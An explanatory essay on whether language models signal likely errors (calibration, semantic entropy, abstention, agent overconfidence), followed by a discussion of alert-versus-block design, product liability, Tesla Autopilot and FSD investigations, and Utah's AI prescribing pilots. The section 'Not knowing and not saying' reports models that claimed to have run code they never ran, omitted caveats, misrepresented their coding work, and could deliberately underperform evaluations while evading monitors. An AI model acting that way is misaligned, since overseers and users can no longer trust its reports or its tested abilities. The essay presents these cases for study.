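These methods are harder to apply to a large language model because its training text covers so many subjects that nobody can draw a clear boundary around it. A question about a rare drug may closely resemble thousands of passages about other drugs. Hendrycks and Gimpel found a similar difficulty in a much smaller system that labelled parts of speech. After training on newspaper text, it could distinguish tweets from newspaper text with an AUC of 0.80, but the AUC was only 0.61 for blogs, which are closer in style to newspapers.

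Familiar wording also doesn't mean the model knows the answer, as the question about Kalai's birthday showed. To catch wrong answers to familiar-sounding questions, a developer needs evidence about the answer, such as the model's confidence in it.

A deployer can draw a narrower boundary. The pharmacy could measure how far each question's features are from those of the questions it has tested its chatbot on, and send unusual ones to a pharmacist. This should catch a question about tax, but it may miss one about a dose for a 4-year-old if the pharmacy tested only questions about 40-year-olds, because the wording is almost identical. Asking for the patient's age and checking it directly would be more reliable.

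Conformal prediction also works best with a narrow task. If the chatbot has to identify which of the pharmacy's drugs a customer means, it can return a short list that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. Free-text answers don't come from a fixed list, so the developer would first need a way to generate and score possible answers. In both cases, the guarantee holds only while customers keep asking the same kinds of question. When a new drug goes on sale, the pharmacy would have to collect questions about it and set the cut-off again.

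## Whether language models know when they are likely to be wrong

A pharmacy that runs a chatbot for questions about doses wants it to send customers to a pharmacist whenever its answer is likely to be wrong. The pharmacy often can't identify these cases from the question alone, because the chatbot may fail on a question that looks like others it has answered correctly. It needs a signal about the answer itself. Language models contain several such signals, but some predict errors poorly, and others are never shown to the user.

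### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, just as it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short. Researchers sort its answers into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps according to the size of the groups:

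ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |share right in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 42 of them right, or 70%, so the gap is 20 points. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, or 60%, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0, or 12 points.

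Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still not be useful. The chatbot got 66 of the 100 questions right, so if it had attached "66%" to every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but the scores would not have shown the pharmacy which answers to check. The AUC, which earlier sections used for the sepsis model and for detectors, measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The chatbot's AUC is only 0.55, because 18 of its 34 wrong answers came with the higher confidence. The pharmacy could fix the calibration by relabelling every "90%" as "70%", but the AUC would still be 0.55.

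ECE can also hide an operating limit. The 40 answers at 60% confidence might include 20 about storing medicines, all of them correct, and 20 about children's doses, only 4 of them correct. Overall, 24 of the 40 would be correct, which matches the 60% confidence, so the group would add nothing to the ECE.

### Four sources of a signal

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This takes almost no extra computation, but the pharmacy can do it only if the model's developer shares the probabilities. It works best when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. With free text, a model may divide its probability between "500 mg" and "half a gram", so both look doubtful even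 though they are the same dose.

The pharmacy can also ask the chatbot to state its confidence as a number. This can be done with any model, but the model generates that number as it does any other text, and it may not match how often the model is right.

A third method is to ask the same question several times. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model without enough knowledge to support an answer may give incompatible answers on different attempts, as one model did with Kalai's birthday. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy from the share of answers in each group, using the same formula as for a classifier's uncertainty. If nine of ten answers mean 500 mg and one means 250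 mg, the semantic entropy is 0.47. If the ten answers are spread evenly over five doses, it is 2.32. The method takes several times as much computation as a single answer, and it cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time. If the training text often repeats an outdated dose, all ten answers may give that dose, and the entropy will be zero. A long answer may contain one unstable claim among many stable ones, so the system has to check each claim separately.

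The fourth source is the model's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the numbers inside the network whether the answer will be right. It needs only one attempt per question, but whoever builds it must have access to the model's internals and a large set of answers already marked right or wrong. It may also fail on questions unlike the ones it was trained on.

### Good self-assessment, then confident answers

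The early evidence was encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that Anthropic's larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were formatted the right way. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, or P(True). These estimates were better when the model was first shown several of its own attempts.

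Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, how likely they were to answer it correctly. They called this estimate P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". P(IK) rose, as it should, when the prompt included relevant source material. A pharmacy that gives its chatbot the leaflet for each drug might therefore get a useful signal about whether the leaflet covers a question. But P(IK) was less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

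Developers then began to train models to give the answers that human raters preferred. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares one model before and after this training. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.7 to 7.4 points. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the comparison shows that a developer's training can make a model's confidence a less reliable sign of whether it is correct.

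### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues note that training on human ratings can reduce false answers, and they blame the remaining errors on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". They prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change the incentive, because guessing is still the better choice whenever the search finds nothing.

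Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, deducts L points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for abstaining. A model whose probability of being correct is p should expect a positive score from answering only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants answering to be worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t therefore sets L = t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure should then abstain, because answering would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average. A model that is 90% sure should answer, because it would earn 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. Ordinary scoring has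 no penalty for wrong answers, so the threshold is zero.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of ordinary scoring favouring the worse model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gets slightly more questions right than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

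The researchers also tested a simple version of the agreement method on four models, all of which have since been superseded. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The published scores imply these results:

| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
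| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones from every model. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. GPT-5 was still wrong on 14% of the questions after its two answers had agreed.

In another part of the experiment, Kalai and colleagues told the models how abstentions would be scored. With scoring equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

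This result complicates the argument about incentives, because the models still guessed too often when the instructions made guessing a losing strategy. Kalai and colleagues could reply that a sentence in a prompt can't undo the effects of training on ordinary scores. But the models may also have overestimated their chances of being right, in which case better scoring rules at test time would not be enough. Changing the reward during training tests the argument more directly.

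### Training that rewards honest confidence

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received a reward for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many answers and the high-scoring ones become more likely. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and errors, so a developer could choose a more cautious setting for medicine than for trivia.

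A developer can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this by subtracting a penalty from the usual score. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states confidence q, the reward is

Y − (q − Y)²

If the model states confidence q and its real chance of being right is p, the penalty averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. A model that is right 30% of the time loses an average of 0.57 points by stating 90% confidence, but only 0.21 by stating 30%. The first term, Y, stops the model from earning full marks by giving an answer it is sure is wrong and stating 0% confidence. When q equals p, the average reward is p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

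Both methods need questions with answers that someone can check, such as maths problems. Questions about whether to see a doctor often don't have such answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) didn't stay calibrated on new tasks, so a model that learned calibration from maths might not stay calibrated on medical advice.

### Questions that a model should not answer

Some questions have no right answer as asked because they leave out necessary information. For example, a parent might ask a pharmacy's chatbot how much medicine to give a child without mentioning the child's weight. The chatbot should reply with a question about the weight, even if it has complete information about the drug.

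*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. Some left out necessary details, while others had unknown answers, rested on false premises, called for subjective judgement or depended on outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step, which usually makes them better at hard problems, worsened their abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science, the subjects this training had covered.

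*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often don't abstain when it isn't, so the failure to abstain may not come from a failure to detect unsolvable problems. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, and the size of the effect may have changed. The mechanism is still a reason for developers to retest abstention after any training meant to improve reasoning.

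### Predicting success on a longer task

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before anyone sees the result. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) therefore extends P(IK), the probability that "I know" a fact, to P(IS), the probability that "I succeed" at a task such as fixing a software bug by editing files and running tests. The estimate can be based on the task description alone, or also on the partial work or the finished repair.

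*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) sets a similar target for confidence during a task. At step t, it should match

P(Y = 1 | h_t)

where Y = 1 means that the whole task eventually succeeds and h_t is everything that has happened so far. The researchers chose the final outcome because many routes can lead to a solution, so it's often unclear whether a single step is right. They also caution that one score for all steps and tasks can mix real foresight with the effects of difficulty and length. An agent could look perceptive merely by giving low confidence to hard tasks, without detecting any of its own mistakes.

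Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model tested was overconfident about its own success, although most predicted it better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would succeed at, except among Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed, even though they had more evidence to judge by.

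Barkan also found that the models chose tasks fairly rationally given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 2, and an agent that succeeds half the time estimates its chance at 80%. It expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, so it accepts the task, but its true average is 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. Some models became less overconfident after seeing their past failures in the prompt and then made much better decisions, but others did not.

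### Current models in late 2026

The best independent comparison of current models is AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis that originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A model's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

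In Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The best models have therefore improved greatly in a year but still differ in how they handle questions they can't answer.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong and declines, or only partly answers, the remaining 10%. It therefore gives a wrong answer to about 69% of the questions it doesn't get right, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis puts the rate for Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, which, combined with that model's net score, implies about 59% right answers and 5% wrong ones. The pharmacy might well prefer Gemini 4 Carbon despite its lower accuracy, because staff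 can send the questions it leaves unanswered to a pharmacist.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it can have answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly, because its net score is not among the top three. A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Conversely, *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, ranked first for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding hallucinations.

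Developers' own tests also indicate that models don't automatically get better at abstaining as they gain knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer restrictions, abstained less often than Mythos 5 on the public AA-Omniscience questions. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score was about the same. The model had no web search in this test, so the error rates don't apply directly to a product that can look things up.

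OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in conversations that users had flagged for errors. OpenAI notes that these conversations are unusually prone to error, so the error rates don't apply to everyday use. The test counts errors, not abstentions, so it doesn't show whether Astra declines to answer when it should.

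### Not knowing and not saying

A model can give a wrong answer without any internal sign of the error, or there can be a sign that the answer leaves out. If there is no sign, training the model to be more candid won't help it warn users, so the deployer needs an outside check. If there is one, the developer could read it directly from the network or train the model to report it.

Anthropic describes an example of the second case. An early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy won decisively "in my runs", though it had no tool for running code. A second system, which translates the model's internal activity into English, produced a translation at that point that included the words "never actually ran it in the session". In other transcripts, the translations suggested that the model treated a caveat as important but left it out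 of the response. The translations can be wrong, and the researchers examined mostly transcripts that their monitoring had already flagged, so these cases don't show how common the problem is.

A deployer's instructions can make a model less candid. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to contradict its own stated beliefs when instructed to. Its written reasoning described the claims as false but low in harm. If a pharmacy told its chatbot always to sound reassuring, the chatbot might therefore leave out doubts that the pharmacy wants customers to see.

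OpenAI gave models a task that required web search when the search tool was unavailable, to test whether they would disclose the problem. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do so ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into false reports, such as claiming to have run checks that they hadn't, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, but those tests don't measure how often it does so in ordinary use.

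Language models sometimes fail to warn of a likely error because their estimates of success are inaccurate, and sometimes because they don't use information they have. Which cause matters more seems to depend on the task. Barkan's agents acted consistently with estimates that were too high, which suggests the first cause. The reasoning models that answered unsolvable problems seem to show the second, since they had internal information that they didn't use. The distinction could also matter in court, because a developer that records an internal sign of error and never acts on it would struggle to argue that it could not have known of the risk.

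### Signals that could support a warning

For short factual answers, the most practical way for a deployer to spot likely errors is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, because this doesn't require access to the model's internals. The pharmacy could ask its chatbot each question five times and, if the doses differ, tell the customer, "The chatbot gave different doses when we repeated your question. Ask a pharmacist before taking this medicine." The pharmacy should not treat agreement as proof that the dose is right, because the chatbot may repeat the same mistake.

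When the answer comes from a fixed list, such as the drugs the pharmacy sells, token probabilities take less computation. The pharmacy would have to check these probabilities against its own test results, separately for each kind of question, and repeat the check whenever the developer changes the model. A developer that controls the model could add a probe, which might also detect uncertainty that the answer doesn't express.

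Stated confidence is weaker evidence. Low confidence is a good reason to check an answer, but users shouldn't skip the check just because the model states high confidence. The earlier experiments on users also suggest that displaying a percentage may not help them. The pharmacy shouldn't depend on the chatbot to detect missing details in a question. It can require the child's age and weight before the chatbot answers.

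On long tasks, an agent's predictions of its own success are too optimistic to base warnings on. The deployer should instead base them on things it can observe, such as whether the tests ran and passed. If a search tool fails, the software around the model can detect the failure and alert the user, even if the model's output does not mention it.

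## When to alert the user and when to block the use

A developer that uses a detector or a confidence score still has to choose how extreme the number must be before the system alerts the user, and whether the system should withhold the result instead. Both choices depend on how often the signal is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose users upload 10,000 photographs to the skin-spot app, and 2% of them are unlike its training data. The detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other photographs. All figures for the app are invented.

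| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar photographs | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Familiar photographs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

Of the 670 alerts, 180 (about 27%) are correct. The detector is fairly good, but familiar photographs outnumber unfamiliar ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces many false alerts. Catching all 200 unfamiliar photographs would raise the share of correct alerts to only 29%, while cutting the false-alert rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%.

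A developer that tested the detector on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar photographs would have found that 95% of the detector's alerts were right. The share of correct alerts also changes after release, even if the detector stays the same. If a phone update made 20% of uploads unfamiliar, 82% of alerts would be right.

### How likely an error must be

An alert is worth giving when the harm it can prevent outweighs the trouble it causes. Let *p* be the chance that the app's result is wrong, *F* the cost of a false alert and *M* the cost of a missed error. If the app gives an alert, the average cost is (1 − *p*)*F*, because the alert is false whenever the result is right. If the app gives no alert, the average cost is *pM*. The app should therefore give an alert when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

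*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a false alert, alerting the user is worthwhile when the probability of an error is above 1/21, or about 5%. Alerts can therefore be worthwhile even if 19 out of 20 are false.

The 27% in the example is the chance that a flagged photograph is unfamiliar, so the developer needs the app's error rates before comparing it with the 5% threshold. If the app is wrong on 30% of unfamiliar photographs and 2% of familiar ones, about 9.5% of flagged results are wrong, and the alert is worth giving. If the app is wrong on only 10% of unfamiliar photographs, the figure falls to about 4%, which is below the threshold, and the alert is no longer worth giving.

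How much worse a miss is than a false alert is a judgement about values, and the threshold depends heavily on it. A missed melanoma can kill, while a false alert may mean a lost afternoon and a doctor's fee for a family. If the developer decides that a miss is 1,000 times worse, the threshold drops to 0.1%. Even familiar photographs have a 2% error rate in this example, so the app would attach an alert to every result, and the alert would become a standing disclaimer.

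### When false alerts weaken true ones

The formula assumes that people act on every alert and that one alert doesn't affect how they treat the next. But people pay less attention to warnings they see often, and in some hospitals doctors override most drug alerts.

Suppose the developer can choose between two settings. The sensitive one catches 95% of harmful errors, but it produces so many false alerts that users heed only 40% of them. The other catches 70%, and users heed 80%. These percentages are assumptions, chosen to show how the trade-off works:

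- sensitive setting: 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of harms prevented
- selective setting: 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% of harms prevented

The selective setting prevents more harm than the sensitive one, even though it misses six times as many errors. The sensitive setting would be better only if users heeded at least 59% of its alerts. The developer would have to test both settings with users, because testing the detector alone can't show how many alerts they will heed.

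### Withholding the result

A block, unlike an alert, doesn't depend on users heeding it. If the app gave no result for flagged photographs, it could prevent nearly all the harm from the errors it catches, unless users found a way around the block. But in the first example, 490 people with ordinary photographs would also get no result.

The developer can reduce that harm. The app could ask for a second photograph in better light, or send the first to a dermatologist. It could also withhold only the "no concern" result and still return "see a doctor", since a wrong referral is much less dangerous than false reassurance. When it withheld a result, the app would have to state plainly that it could not assess the spot and that a doctor should look at it. Otherwise, users might learn that a missing result usually means "no concern".

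Some limits don't need a statistical detector. The app can ask for the patient's age and decline to assess anyone under 18, although some parents may enter a false age.

### Safer design comes before a warning

The law also limits when a developer may choose an alert over a block. Under comment l to section 2 of the Third Restatement, if a manufacturer can reasonably design a risk out of a product, it must do so rather than give a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. The comment's reasons are that a warning may not reach users, and that those it reaches may be inattentive or have too little motivation to follow it. These reasons match the experiments on warnings.

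The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic was injured when a 16-inch tyre exploded as he tried to mount it on a slightly larger rim. A label on the tyre warned against doing this and pictured the result. The court upheld the finding of a design defect anyway, because a safer design for the tyre's inner edge was available.

Other courts have given warnings more weight. In *Hood v. Ryobi America Corp.* (1999), a man removed the blade guards from a saw despite clear warnings, and the blade flew off and injured him. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying Maryland law, ruled for the manufacturer. It followed the older approach of comment j to section 402A, under which a product with an adequate warning is not defective if it is safe when people follow the warning.

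The recitals to the EU's product liability directive support the same conclusion as comment l. Under them, a manufacturer can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". The recitals also count some misuse as foreseeable use, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the ordinary behaviour of children. A developer that knows parents will try the skin-spot app on their children would therefore struggle to rely on a sentence telling parents not to.

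Under either system, an injured child's family could argue that the app should have asked for the patient's age and declined to assess children. An age check costs almost nothing to build. The developer's better argument would be that the check would have made no difference, if there were evidence that the parent would have entered a false age.

### What a restriction takes away

The main argument against blocking is that it also prevents lawful and helpful uses. A driver may use lane-keeping safely on a straight, empty road that falls outside the manufacturer's stated conditions. A family that must wait three months to see a dermatologist may be better off with a fallible result from the skin-spot app than with none. If the app blocks them, they may ask a general chatbot that nobody has tested on skin. An alert leaves the decision to the user, who knows about circumstances that the developer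 does not.

Comment l partly answers this objection, because it requires only a design that a manufacturer can reasonably adopt. To decide whether an alternative is reasonable, a court can consider its cost, its effect on the product's usefulness and whether it would narrow consumers' choice of products. The app could refuse to assess children without affecting adult users. A court would be much less likely to expect it to refuse all phone photographs, because that would make it useless at home.

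Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have raised a related concern in Tesla's appeal from the *Benavides* verdict. The states argue that excessive punitive damages deter innovation that benefits society. A court could accept this argument about the size of awards and still require a restriction. But a company that fears a very large award may withdraw a feature when a narrower limit would have been enough.

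Alerting the user instead of blocking the use is hardest to justify when the danger falls on someone who never agreed to it. An adult who ignores the skin-spot app's alert mainly risks their own health, but a driver who ignores a car's alert also puts pedestrians at risk, and a parent who ignores an alert may be taking the risk on a child's behalf.

### The Autopilot recall

Tesla relied mostly on alerts when it recalled about two million cars in December 2023. The recall followed an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes the agency's analysis of 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside 489, for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver's fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time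 to respond to. In another 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111 the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. It blamed a mismatch between "weak usage controls and high control authority", meaning Autopilot did much of the driving but did too little to keep drivers attentive. In its recall filing, Tesla accepted that the controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse.

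The remedy was a software update, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

- larger alerts, placed higher on the screen in two models
- closer monitoring just after a driver switches Autopilot on
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- an optional way to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the lever, so that an accidental turn of the wheel cancels the whole system
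- a one-week suspension after three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera

The suspension is the only part of the remedy that takes Autopilot away from a driver. It would probably have stopped George McGee from using the system for at least a week, given his many strikeouts. No part of the remedy prevents drivers from using Autopilot on roads Tesla did not design it for. Tesla responded to that problem by requiring drivers to pay more attention, although a car with location data could block the system from switching on.

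NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened an inquiry into the remedy the same day. It had already identified 20 crashes in updated cars, across the same three categories. When its engineers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the old and new software began warning the driver. Many owners had to turn on the one-pull option themselves, and drivers could turn it off, even while the car was moving.

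Twenty crashes across two million cars don't prove that the remedy failed, because some would occur even if it had greatly reduced the crash rate. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update so that it could compare the rates. The covered-camera test is more direct evidence of a weakness, but it concerns only one situation. The inquiry still appears to be open.

The recall shows how easily a company can reach its users through software. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) had received the update by January 2026. But the figure measures only installations, so it doesn't show whether drivers now pay more attention.

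### Alerts that come too late

A second NHTSA investigation concerns software that detects operating limits. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does more of the driving than Autopilot but also requires constant supervision. It relies entirely on cameras, which glare, fog and dust can impair. Tesla introduced the software when it began to phase out radar in 2021, to detect poor visibility and alert the driver.

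In March 2026, NHTSA extended its investigation of that software to about 3.2 million vehicles. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla began work on a better version the day after it reported the fatal crash. That version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's own analysis. NHTSA is examining six more incidents and suspects that gaps in Tesla's data have led to under-reporting.

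An alert just before impact is little better than none. At 60 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 300 feet to stop. At that speed, the car covers 300 feet in 3.4 seconds, so a driver alerted any later than that before reaching a stationary obstacle can't stop in time, however attentive they are. Lowering the alert threshold could give drivers more time, but it would also cause more false alerts on every sunny evening.

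NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, asks about this trade-off. It requests the thresholds, the counts of true and false detections, and any loss of true detections that followed changes meant to reduce false ones. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have wanted to make a frequent alert less annoying, which could help drivers take serious alerts seriously. But without a chime, a driver who is looking away won't notice the alert.

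The letter also asks whether Tesla's public statements match what FSD can do. When someone posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk replied, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions." A driver who believed him would have less reason to act on an alert about visibility.

Better alerts may not be enough, because the system relies on the same cameras to see the road and to detect when they can't see it. In further crashes that NHTSA found through Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A separate sensor might not fail at the same moment, so adding one could be the kind of safer design that comment l favours. NHTSA has asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that radar has a safety benefit, but it doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers concluded or whether radar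 would have prevented these crashes.

The car could also slow down as visibility falls, before it has confirmed a problem. False alarms then create a different risk, because a car that slows for no reason may surprise the driver behind. This risk may be small. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA ended its inquiry into sudden slowing by Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard.

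Tesla's answers to the letter were due on 12 August. According to Electrek (2026), the next step for an investigation at this stage is either closure or a push for a recall.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has instead limited what an AI system that prescribes acne medicine can do. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has allowed Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which rules out isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. The AI can still choose the wrong cream, but the limit prevents it from prescribing isotretinoin even if nothing detects that it is about to make a mistake.

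Doctors' oversight loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards, and after that a doctor checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to 12 months and to the service the company described in its proposal. The agreement is not a state endorsement, and patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under laws it does not waive.

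The stages produce some evidence, but not much. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, and 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%. Those limits assume that the doctors notice the errors, but a doctor approving the 90th sensible prescription in a row may not look very closely. The early patients may also not include unusual cases. If 2% of patients have a condition that makes a standard treatment unsuitable, there is a 13% chance that none of the first 100 have it.

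An earlier Utah pilot covers many more drugs but gives the AI a simpler task. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a system from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. A doctor has already chosen each drug, so the AI decides only whether the patient should continue taking it. Doctors review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients as they happen and for the next 1,000 afterwards.

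That pilot still drew objections. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board sent a letter of concern, which the state answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Supporters answer that restrictions also harm patients, because people who can't see or afford a doctor may run out of medicine. In the department's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, a co-founder of Doctronic attributes more than $100 billion a year in avoidable medical costs to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Patients miss doses for many reasons besides the difficulty of renewing a prescription, so the pilot could save only part of that sum.

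The developer of the skin-spot app could copy Utah's stages for photographs taken in poor light, and reduce the doctors' role once the app had performed well on enough confirmed melanomas. The developer couldn't do the same for children, because melanoma is so rare in them that the first 500 photographs, and even the next 5,000, would almost certainly include no case. Without cases, the doctors couldn't judge whether the app misses the disease, so the developer would have to keep a doctor in charge of every child's result or decline to assess children at all.
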